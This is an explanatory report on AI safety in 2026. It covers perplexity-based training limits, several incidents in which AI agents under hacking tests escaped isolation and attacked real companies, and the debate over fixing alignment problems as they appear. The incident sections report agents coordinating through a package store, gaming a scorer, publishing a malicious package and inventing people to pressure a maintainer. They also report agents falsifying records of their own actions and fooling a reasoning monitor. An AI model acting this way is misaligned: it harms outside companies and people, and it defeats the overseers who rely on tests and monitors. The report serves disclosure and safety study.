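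On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers measure a model's ability to predict data directly, without tests of this kind. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI's abilities come mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data. News had broken two days earlier that an unreleased Anthropic model had proved the Riemann hypothesis, and *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) describes an industry alarmed by how quickly AI was speeding up its own development.

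*Perplexity* does this. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually occur in a text, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. The natural logarithm of perplexity is the loss that developers already track in pretraining.

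The text must be new to the model, or a good score might only show that the model had memorized it. OpenAI has used its own private code for this since at least GPT-4.5, according to Weights & Biases.

Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not train a model past a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior. Such limits are appealing because a developer can forecast loss, from which perplexity is calculated, before training and can measure it without waiting for a model to show a dangerous skill.

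Perplexity scores are harder to compare between companies than roentgen measurements were between clinics. Suppose one model splits a text into four tokens, another splits it into two, and both give the whole text a probability of 1/256. The first model's perplexity is 4 and the second's is 16, although they predicted the text equally well. Researchers can correct for this by using a unit of text that does not depend on how a model divides it, but companies would also have to agree on which text to use.

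A company could also make its model's perplexity worse on purpose. Ivanov points out in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that a model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, even though its perplexity is infinite because it gives some correct tokens zero probability.

A more basic problem is that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, made this the center of a reply on December 4. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had led the 2020 study that made the smooth fall of loss widely known, and still calls loss an excellent research tool. But he doubted that it could serve as a limit on its own. His evidence included OpenAI's own models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

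| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have nearly the same loss but differ by 22 points, more than a year's progress at Epoch's recent rate. A limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also rose from 130 to 140 with hardly any change in loss. Kaplan concluded that loss indicates the least a model is likely to be able to do, but not the most.

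Limiting only pretraining would be like limiting an X-ray tube's current but not the exposure time. Kaplan expected companies to respond by doing more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. He took 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores to a formula:

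score = *a* + *b* × log perplexity + *c* × release date

The last term gives the improvement over time among models with equal perplexity, which was 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a plausible range of 35–75%, so a strict limit on perplexity would at most halve the rate of progress. That could still be worthwhile, but Ivanov was unsure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models, and a company facing a limit would have more reason to improve its reinforcement learning than these developers had.

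Kaplan supports sharing loss figures and proposed adding three measurements: a score for the finished model, such as the Epoch index; tests of whether models can evade the systems that monitor them; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These cover more of what makes a model dangerous than perplexity does, but they bring back the problems that perplexity was meant to avoid. Models can reach the top scores on the tests behind the index, and a model that recognizes a monitoring test may not try its hardest to evade the monitors.

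## AI tests that caused harm, 2026, and what developers changed

A hacking test run with a model's safeguards switched off is safe only if the model cannot harm anything real. In 2026, models under test at five organizations reached real people or companies, so the tests caused harm, as the hand test for X-ray tubes once did.

The models were working as *agents*, meaning that they carried out long tasks on a computer and chose each step themselves.

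### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent receives a known flaw in a program and has to build a working attack on it. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string of characters called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate environment with no direct internet connection. The agents could install software only through an internal package store. OpenAI regarded this setup as highly isolated and intended it to prevent the agents from contacting one another.

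The package store gave agents a way around both barriers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and could have earned a perfect score by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI had never set it up to do.

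The agents spent days looking for ways to get past it. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to look for clues about the scorer. They used login credentials already exposed online, took control of parts of the company's systems and downloaded private code. METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognized that it was unethical and outside their task.

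Hugging Face detected the intrusion first. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts that it announced the attack on July 16 without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on July 19, because agents had also broken into OpenAI's systems. The next day the two companies found that they held the same stolen credentials, and OpenAI told the public on July 21.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. In its technical report, it describes agents leaving notes for one another in the package store in May. Staff traced a June 27 security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were passing messages, but advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the store. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed testing on July 7, but agents found a new way out the next day.

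### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own records. On July 23 it began searching 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30.

Anthropic had believed that these tests were offline, and its instructions told the models so. But because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the tests, the internet connection was open. Three models found it:

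- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It did this in four separate runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. In about an hour, 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.
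- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The earliest of these attacks dated from April. The two affected companies that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The search had missed some records. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

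### The British test, and Meta and Google

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had left the internet connection open on purpose, because a human attacker would have one and the agents needed it to download tools. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

Between July 25 and 28, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

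The institute's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. It stopped every run within an hour of the alert and published its report on August 4.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. If the two models were equally prone to misbehave, a gap at least this large in Sol's favor would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they were not, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

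Meta and Google had similar cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Both developers confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems.

| Test | What the testers believed | Outside activity began | How they found out | Time until public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
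| OpenAI | No route to the internet | July 8 | Security alert, July 19 | 13 days |
| Anthropic, first three | No internet connection | April | Search of old records, July 24 | Over 3 months |
| Anthropic, fourth | No internet connection | January | Second search, August | About 8 months |
| AISI | Open connection an acceptable risk | July 25 | Security alert, July 28 | 10 days |

Once they knew, all three organizations went public fairly quickly. Most of the delay came before anyone had noticed.

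### Faulty setup, recklessness or something worse?

At first Anthropic mainly blamed the setup. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, so the models had some reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos similarly blamed both companies' incidents mainly on containment failures that familiar security measures could have prevented.

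Impossible tasks were another fault in the setup. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Epoch AI describes another case in which a model accidentally received an impossible security challenge and tried to get into the system that ran the test. Some of the British runs also had faulty instructions that made the task look unsolvable within the rules. But in other runs the agent broke the rules even though it had what it needed to solve the task properly.

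By September Anthropic had changed its mind, admitting in a later assessment that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now blamed *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and *recklessness*, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task.

Researchers got the best evidence by rerunning Mythos 5 from points partway through the PyPI attack. When they made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that were shown the same computer output without the history of the attack were much more likely to identify the system as real. The research model's decision to stop also became less reassuring, because it continued in most reruns.

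When Britain's AISI replayed its own test, it told Mythos 5 that the target was a real person with no connection to the exercise. AISI (2026) reported in October that the attack rate did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

The person in the replay was simulated, so a model that recognized this had no reason to stop. That weakens the result, but the model's own answers about harm make it hard to dismiss. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the replays. It reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating people as simulated, and that tests of other companies' models had similar results. It advises testers to count an attack as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that nothing is real.

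In Anthropic's simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

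In its four incidents, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals of their own, were trying to escape human control, or attempted to conceal what they did. The other two cases are more troubling. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic called Mythos 5's conduct in the British test "a severe form of dishonesty". At OpenAI, at least 96 of roughly 1,300 agents falsified part of the record of their own actions. Those trials were small, and wherever METR could see a motive, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

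Some of OpenAI's agents also gave up their own chance of success to run experiments for the group. One coordinator asked another agent to accept "permadeath", the permanent loss of its task. Narrow pursuit of an assigned task does not explain this well. OpenAI attributes it to having trained the models to cooperate through an official tool, a habit that carried over to channels nobody had approved.

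Training probably contributed to the cheating too. OpenAI found that one of the main model's training runs had rewarded it for getting around restrictions, and that the model probed its surroundings more often as training went on. To test the idea, researchers in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Before this training, it did nothing as severe. The experiment shows that flawed training tasks can produce such behavior, but Anthropic could not find a single cause for what Mythos 5 did.

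### Better isolation and live monitoring

The argument over causes has limited bearing on how to run the next test. A sealed network protects outsiders whether the model is confused, reckless or worse, just as a lead box protected people whatever an X-ray tube was emitting.

Anthropic paused its hacking tests and added a monitor that blocks escape attempts before they happen. It now expects outside testers to confirm before each test that the network is closed and the task can be solved. They must also phrase limits as instructions. The statement "You do not have internet access" was false in these tests, and a model could take it as proof that everything it reached was simulated. The instruction "You should not access the internet" would still have applied when the connection turned out to be open.

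These changes directly address the problem in Anthropic's tests, since none of the four prompts had specified which systems were off limits. But an instruction alone is weak protection. Agents in ExploitGym had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and they tried hard to get around that restriction.

Live monitoring matters because Anthropic had usually checked outside tests by reviewing a sample of the records afterward. Its four incidents involved seven runs. If a reviewer reads a random tenth of the records, the chance of seeing at least one of the seven is

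1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

and by then the attack is over. The new blocking monitor caught these behaviors reliably when Anthropic tried it on them. A second monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, missed the PyPI attack because Mythos 5's argument that everything was simulated persuaded it too.

OpenAI removed the package store from its test environments, put several independent barriers around risky tests, and is building a way to shut down a whole set of runs at once. That would have helped in July but not on June 27, when the alarm worked and staff correctly identified the cause but let the test continue. OpenAI also plans to centralize its incident response, which comes closer to addressing that failure.

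The British institute now requires a reason for allowing internet access and is adding monitoring designed for its tests. Mythos 5 could not have contacted the maintainer without an open connection, so restricting access would have prevented the worst part of that incident, though it would also have made the test somewhat less realistic.

### What the published reports achieved

An account of a failed test, like the near misses Cooper collected from anesthetists, can help people who were not involved. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found attacks that had gone unnoticed for months. This is unusually clear evidence that disclosure works, and it suggests that Anthropic might have kept missing the attacks if OpenAI had said nothing.

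Early reports can be wrong. OpenAI (2026) first said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* points out that the August reports gave a different motive and moved the start of events back to May. The two motives overlap. When METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack, it found that 97 were seeking information about the scorer and 89 were seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts. Anthropic also changed its explanation within six weeks. Publishing later would have given both companies more time to correct their accounts, but it would also have delayed checks by others.

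Anthropic's July report compared its incidents favorably with OpenAI's, and some observers suspected showmanship. In Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, the analyst Chirag Mehta jokingly summed up Anthropic's message as "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." But a company looking for good publicity probably would not have reported a fourth case in September and given a less flattering explanation.

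The developers' main defense is that the public uses these models with safeguards that the tests had switched off. OpenAI estimates that its agents were over 100 times less likely to break into other systems when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three main attacks. The developers can also argue that tests exist to reveal this kind of behavior before release. Both points are fair, but the safeguards on a finished product do not protect outsiders during a test, and outsiders such as Hugging Face never agreed to take part.

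### Assessors inside the companies

METR's investigation showed that outsiders can learn a lot inside a company, but that the company can still control a lot. Two METR employees and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 records of agents' work, far too many to read themselves, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of that model, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading.

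OpenAI chose the dates METR investigated, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the messages in May and the break-in at OpenAI on July 19. METR also could not assess the quality of OpenAI's response, including its decision to let the June run continue. OpenAI could remove any confidential information, but METR could state whether an important omission remained, and it reported none beyond those it had marked. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had affected "judgment calls" in drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

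In the fall both companies made longer-term arrangements with outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have nearly the same access as its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. Its other outside evaluators get less access and less freedom to publish. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

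Outside assessors can make it harder for a company to overlook a warning or describe an incident too favorably, although they cannot seal a network. One might have questioned the decision of June 27. This depends on whether assessors see tests while they are running and whether the agreed scope includes the company's response.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, it will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, so it would be unfair to judge it only as a remedy for the summer's failures.

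The 14-day wait would do little to prevent attacks like these, because they happened during testing, which is what the wait leaves time for. It could still give testers a chance to discover bad behavior before a model begins helping to build its successor. The British institute noticed its incident after 3 days and OpenAI after 11, so 14 days would have been enough for both. Anthropic took about three months to find its first three incidents and seven months to find the fourth. For the wait to be useful, its new monitors will have to find incidents much faster than its old reviews did.

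Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the longer delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its competitors have not stopped.

That estimate does not count whatever Anthropic fixes during the six weeks. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for problems such as being broken or allowing cheating. A pause of similar length could remove some of the conditions that seem to teach models to behave this way, even if it barely delays the next dangerous ability.

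## Can AI be made safe by correcting problems as they appear? The dispute, 2019–2026

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI removed the package store that its agents had misused, and Anthropic changed its test instructions and added a new monitor. Both companies were repairing faults that had already let models attack outsiders. People disagree about whether developers can keep AI safe this way as it becomes more capable. Much of the argument concerns *alignment*, or getting an AI system to act as its developers and users intend.

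The economics blogger Nicholas Decker thinks that correcting problems as they appear will be enough to make AI safe. In *AI Alignment is the Default*, he objects to AI 2040, a proposal to pause AI development at a high level of ability, use the AI to research alignment, and only then continue. He expects AI safety to resemble aviation safety, which has no grand theory of why airplanes crash. If metal fatigue in an engine causes a crash, regulators require engine inspections. Engineers also test parts in advance, build in redundancy and watch for odd readings, so they can discover some problems without a crash.

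Decker adds that nobody can do this for a machine that does not exist yet. In the 2000s, people who worried about AI imagined a discrete program and did not foresee machine learning. He therefore doubts that researchers would find anything deep during a pause. One reader replied that the pause would begin only once developers had highly capable systems to study, which answers part of his objection.

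Decker's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (University of North Dakota, 2025) dates the first death in an airplane accident to 1908 and counts more than 89,000 accidents since. Decker, who studies air safety, thinks the AI industry resembles aviation in its dangerous early years. Investigators learned from one crash after another, and no single crash was large enough to end that process. Aviation also has more theory than Decker's comparison suggests. An engineer who finds a fatigue crack in one engine can estimate how long similar parts will last, but AI developers cannot yet make a comparable prediction from a fault in a model.

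### Resilience instead of prediction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favor dealing with problems as they appear, but their case depends less on making models behave well. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that organizations trust a system with important decisions only after it has done less important work reliably. They imagine a robot told to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might steal them, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it could do serious damage.

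Narayanan and Kapoor expect some faults to get through, so they would put the main defenses outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a swindler, but an email filter can block a fraudulent one whoever wrote it. They also want incident reports, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, which would help whether or not AI turns out to be catastrophically dangerous. They distrust numerical forecasts of catastrophe because nobody has a record of similar events, or a precise model, to calculate the odds from.

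A defense outside the model is valuable because it works without a theory of the model. The argument for such defenses is weaker where it assumes that people will stop after a failed test. OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the June alert, and agents attacked Hugging Face two weeks later.

### Learning not to get caught

Scott Alexander answered Decker on Astral Codex Ten in 2026 by asking whether the same method would work on Decker. In his parable, slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, until he stops doing either. The demons conclude that beating works and plan to make a million copies of him with superhuman strength. The copies would behave only until the demons could no longer punish them.

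Alexander places AI somewhere between people and airplanes, which do not try to hide a cracked engine from inspectors. He cites the Hugging Face attack as evidence. The agents worked out how the scorer might catch them, and some falsified records, although at least one of the models had been trained against deception. He argues that when developers reward success and penalize the cheating they detect, they also reward the cheating they miss.

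A simple calculation shows when this happens. Suppose that a success earns one point, an honest attempt succeeds with probability *s*, trainers catch a share *d* of cheating, and a cheat they catch loses *P* points. Cheating that otherwise always works then earns (1 − *d*) − *dP* on average, while honest work earns *s*. Cheating pays when

*d* < (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 + *P*)

On an impossible task, *s* is zero. If the penalty equals the reward, cheating on such a task scores higher on average than honest work unless trainers catch at least half of it. On a task that the model can solve honestly nine times out of ten, cheating scores higher only if trainers catch less than 5% of it. Removing impossible tasks therefore helps a great deal. Raising the penalty also helps, but not against cheating that trainers never detect.

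In the Cold Takes post *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky had called a similar difficulty the "Lance Armstrong problem", after the cyclist who passed many drug tests while doping. A model that passes its safety tests may be safe, or it may be good at hiding that it is dangerous.

Alexander admits that the attack is imperfect evidence. Some research suggests that models that learn to cheat on one kind of training task do not immediately misbehave in very different settings, and companies may stop using impossible tasks. The agents also did little to hide from people. He thinks a revolt like the one in his parable would require agents with more persistent tasks, a better understanding that humans might intervene, and greater abilities. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared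 with cheating six months earlier. Her percentage is not based on a scale, but it shows how seriously she took the change.

### Building without a science of minds

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that developers cannot justify confidence in systems they do not understand. He expects research into how models work to make them more powerful before it makes them safe, because anyone who understands a messy system well enough to direct it will also see how to make it work better.

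Soares also argues that regulators have little basis for choosing between companies' safety approaches without a theory that predicts when each would fail. One company may report that its model rarely says anything offensive, another that its model showed no ability to deceive in tests, and a third that it has set AIs to watch one another.

Finally, some uses of AI will differ from every test. If people made Bob mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country, his good conduct would be weak evidence of how he would behave once he commanded an army, because he would know that the townspeople could still beat him up or deny him the job. A theory might predict what tests can't show, but it would have to work on its first important use. Newton's mechanics passed centuries of tests and still fails near the speed of light, and the only warnings were small anomalies, such as a slight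 error in the predicted orbit of Mercury.

Soares would accept evidence of real understanding, such as researchers predicting a model's strange failures before anyone has seen them. He doubts that this will come in time, so he recommends stopping. One reader replied with the example of the Wright brothers, who found that much of the published data on wings was wrong, collected their own, and solved the problem of control once their glider flew well enough for them to work on it. The example supports Decker, but the Wrights could build another glider after a crash, and Soares's argument is about an attempt that nobody can repeat.

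### Olah's scale of difficulty

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, drew a graph that puts these positions on one scale. It shows how likely different camps consider each level of difficulty, from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P vs. NP" to "impossible". Apollo was the American program that put people on the moon, and P versus NP is a famous unsolved problem in computer science. The graph builds on Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which says the company is not confident that AI will go well.

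Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, applied the scale in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). If developers only have to train away bad behavior that they can easily detect, the problem is at the steam engine level or below, and he thinks they can solve it. But he thinks the problem could well be harder, at the Apollo level. Correction works now because a person can read what a model did, decide whether it was wrong, and retrain the model. A much more capable model might do work too complex for anyone to check, so developers would not know what to correct.

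Hubinger was most worried about training models on long projects, such as running a business, because money and influence help with almost any long-term goal. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this at 20–25%. By late 2025 he thought developers had done so little of this training that the good record of existing models provided almost no evidence about the risk. Jan Leike, also at Anthropic, similarly said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman.

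*How hard a problem is alignment* (2026) tries to put numbers on the scale by estimating the work each problem took, in person-years:

| Problem | Estimated person-years |
|---|---|
| Steam engine safety, 1700–1900 | 15,000–30,000 |
| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | About 3.5 million |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 |
| AI safety, so far | 3,600–27,000 |

Its author guesses that AI safety is 10–20% finished. These figures imply a total of between 18,000 (3,600 ÷ 0.2) and 270,000 (27,000 ÷ 0.1) person-years. The author concludes that alignment is probably harder than steam engine safety and easier than Apollo, though the low end of the estimate falls within the steam engine range. The estimates are rough because the author got most of them from AI models. The guess about progress is also circular, since estimating the share finished requires knowing the size of the whole job.

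Michael Dickens objects in *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* that even that level of difficulty is alarming. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and eventually gave up trying to fix its problems. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle without brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and allegedly crashed it into a wall. Cugnot could have added brakes afterward, but Dickens argues that nobody will get to fix a comparable fault in the first AI able to overpower people.

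Some readers replied that Olah's "steam engine" level already assumes that developers do not have to get everything right the first time. They also expected AI to develop gradually, with many smaller models before the largest. That is probably what Olah meant, but Cugnot's steam vehicle also followed gradual development, and decades of work on steam pumps had not shown that it would need brakes. How much work a problem takes is a separate question from how much harm failures cause along the way. Steam engineers were free to fail only in the sense that civilization survived. Explosions on American steamboats had killed more than 2,500 people by 1848.

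### Intellectual debt and the anesthetics argument

Zittrain (2019), in *Intellectual Debt*, uses the title phrase for what people take on when they use answers before anyone can explain them. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but nobody could explain how it works until 1995. People were right to take it in the meantime. The debt becomes dangerous when conditions change, because there is no theory to show where the answers stop being reliable. For example, Google's image recognition system identified a photograph of a cat as guacamole after MIT students altered the image so slightly that it looked the same to people.

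Zittrain also worries about systems that affect one another. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used simple pricing programs for the same book about flies. One set its price at 99.83% of its rival's, and the other at 127.059% of the first one's, so each round multiplied the price by about 1.27. At that rate a $50 book would pass $1.7 million, roughly the price the sellers reached, in 44 rounds. Each rule made sense by itself, so inspecting either program alone would not have revealed a fault. Zittrain recommends keeping a record of where people rely on unexplained answers, so that researchers can look for explanations where the stakes are highest.

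A common reply is that medicine already has such debt. Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019) reports that the computer scientist Regina Barzilay considers it a myth that doctors must understand how an AI system makes a decision before they can use it. Clinicians use many technologies they do not really understand, including anesthetics, the usual example, and lithium for mental illness.

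The argument works for a system like the one in the article, which had done better than the standard method on mammograms from about 4,000 women. Doctors can check its predictions against what later happens to patients, just as a clinical trial can show that a drug works without showing why. The argument works less well for an agent that chooses its own actions, because the people overseeing it may lack two advantages that anesthetists have. Anesthetists know how their patients die and can act in time, and the drug they give is the same as the drug in the trial.

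Developers understand some dangers well enough to rely on a sealed network. But they have no instrument that measures a model's intentions the way an oximeter measures blood oxygen, and they replace their models every few months.

### Harms that cause no crash

Decker's method depends on somebody noticing a fault. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* (2026) compares AI with PFAS, persistent chemicals that manufacturers put in raincoats and food packaging. Around 1961, toxicologists at DuPont found that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up.

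The essay expects some of AI's harms to build up in the same way. It is easy to see when a hiring program rejects an applicant outright, but not when it keeps ranking certain applicants slightly lower. Suppose such a program reduces one group's chance of an interview from 10% to 9%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need to compare about

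(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.91) ÷ 0.01² ≈ 13,500

applicants in each group. No applicant could notice it alone, and the employer or the software company might hold the only records large enough to reveal it.

The comparison is a good argument for giving outside researchers access to data, but it does not show how much hidden harm AI is doing. The essay also acknowledges that small changes to a model can alter its safety, while the physics of radiation stays the same. It adds that restricting systems that produce text raises questions of free expression.

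### Small early exposure

Each precaution that worked on earlier hazards depended on some fact about the hazard. Starting small works if the small case resembles the large one and the harm appears before people expand. Self-driving cars come close to meeting these conditions. A crash is visible at once, and people can usually tell whose car caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast Waymo, which expanded cautiously, with Cruise, which was more aggressive, had a worse safety record and lost its license.

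Agents are harder to try out on a small scale. In the Hugging Face case, they pooled what they had learned, so a trial with one agent could not have revealed how they would behave as a group. Similar behavior appeared on a smaller scale in May, when agents left one another notes, but OpenAI did not recognize what it meant. A small trial also cannot resolve Soares's worry about Bob, whose opportunities change when he gains real power.

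### Close monitoring

Monitoring works if somebody can recognize trouble in time to stop it. In 2025, Hubinger judged that people could still understand what models did by reading the records, although they sometimes needed another model's help with long records. By the summer of 2026, METR was relying on one of the models under investigation to do most of the reading.

Decker expects AIs to be good at watching other AIs, and compares this monitoring to a dictatorship that can see its citizens' inner desires. His readers objected that nobody can yet read a model's motives reliably, and that the monitor is often less capable than the model it watches. At Anthropic, a monitor that blocks escape attempts caught the behavior in tests, while another that read Mythos 5's reasoning accepted the model's excuse. A developer may do better to watch for forbidden actions than to judge a model's explanation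 of them, though one case is not much to go on.

### Safety margins

A safety margin requires a unit of measurement and some idea of where harm begins. The radium committee had both, so it could set a limit by dividing by ten. AI developers have no agreed unit, and tests show only the minimum a model can do. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), a paper for MIRI, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five companies' frameworks. They praised Anthropic for looking for abilities that appear before the dangerous ones, which is a kind of margin. But none of the five companies estimated the risk from dangers it had not thought of.

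Even a good margin would shrink as AI abilities grow. A tenfold margin for radium lasts because radium's toxicity stays the same, but if a dangerous AI ability doubled every four months, a tenfold margin would last 4 × log₂10, or about 13 months. That doubling time is hypothetical, but the British test of a simulated company network shows that a margin can disappear suddenly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, while its GPT-6 Astra always did.

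### Near-miss reports

Reports of near misses help if people notice, publish and act on them, and if the lesson still applies to the next model. Collman and colleagues describe how the petroleum industry uses investigations to document risks that the organization had not expected, which managers must then either reduce or formally accept. *We Know What It Looks Like When a Problem Is Being Treated with Respect*, an online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes a similar comparison with air traffic control. It says controllers take even minor oddities seriously because catastrophic failures often consist of many small malfunctions.

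Publishing incident reports is the precaution with the best evidence so far. Anthropic found its own incidents because OpenAI had published one. Pilots read accident reports to make the next flight safer, but later models might learn from a detailed public report what investigators look for, much as the ExploitGym paper led agents to expect checks on their answers. Companies could reduce this risk by keeping some detection methods private, though that would make their work harder for outsiders to check.

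### Outside inspection

Inspectors need independence, access and a way to tell good evidence from bad. The steamboat inspectors of 1852 had a pressure test that a weak boiler was likely to fail. AI inspectors have no single equivalent test, which is Soares's point about real and fake solutions.

Inspectors can still improve a company's work. When Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report, two review teams endorsed its estimate of the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. The company substantially revised its account of how harm might occur, and changed its training to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. METR's employees now also have broad access inside Anthropic. But the companies still choose their inspectors and agree on what they may examine. None of this shows whether an inspector could stop a release a company wanted.

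### Limits on spread

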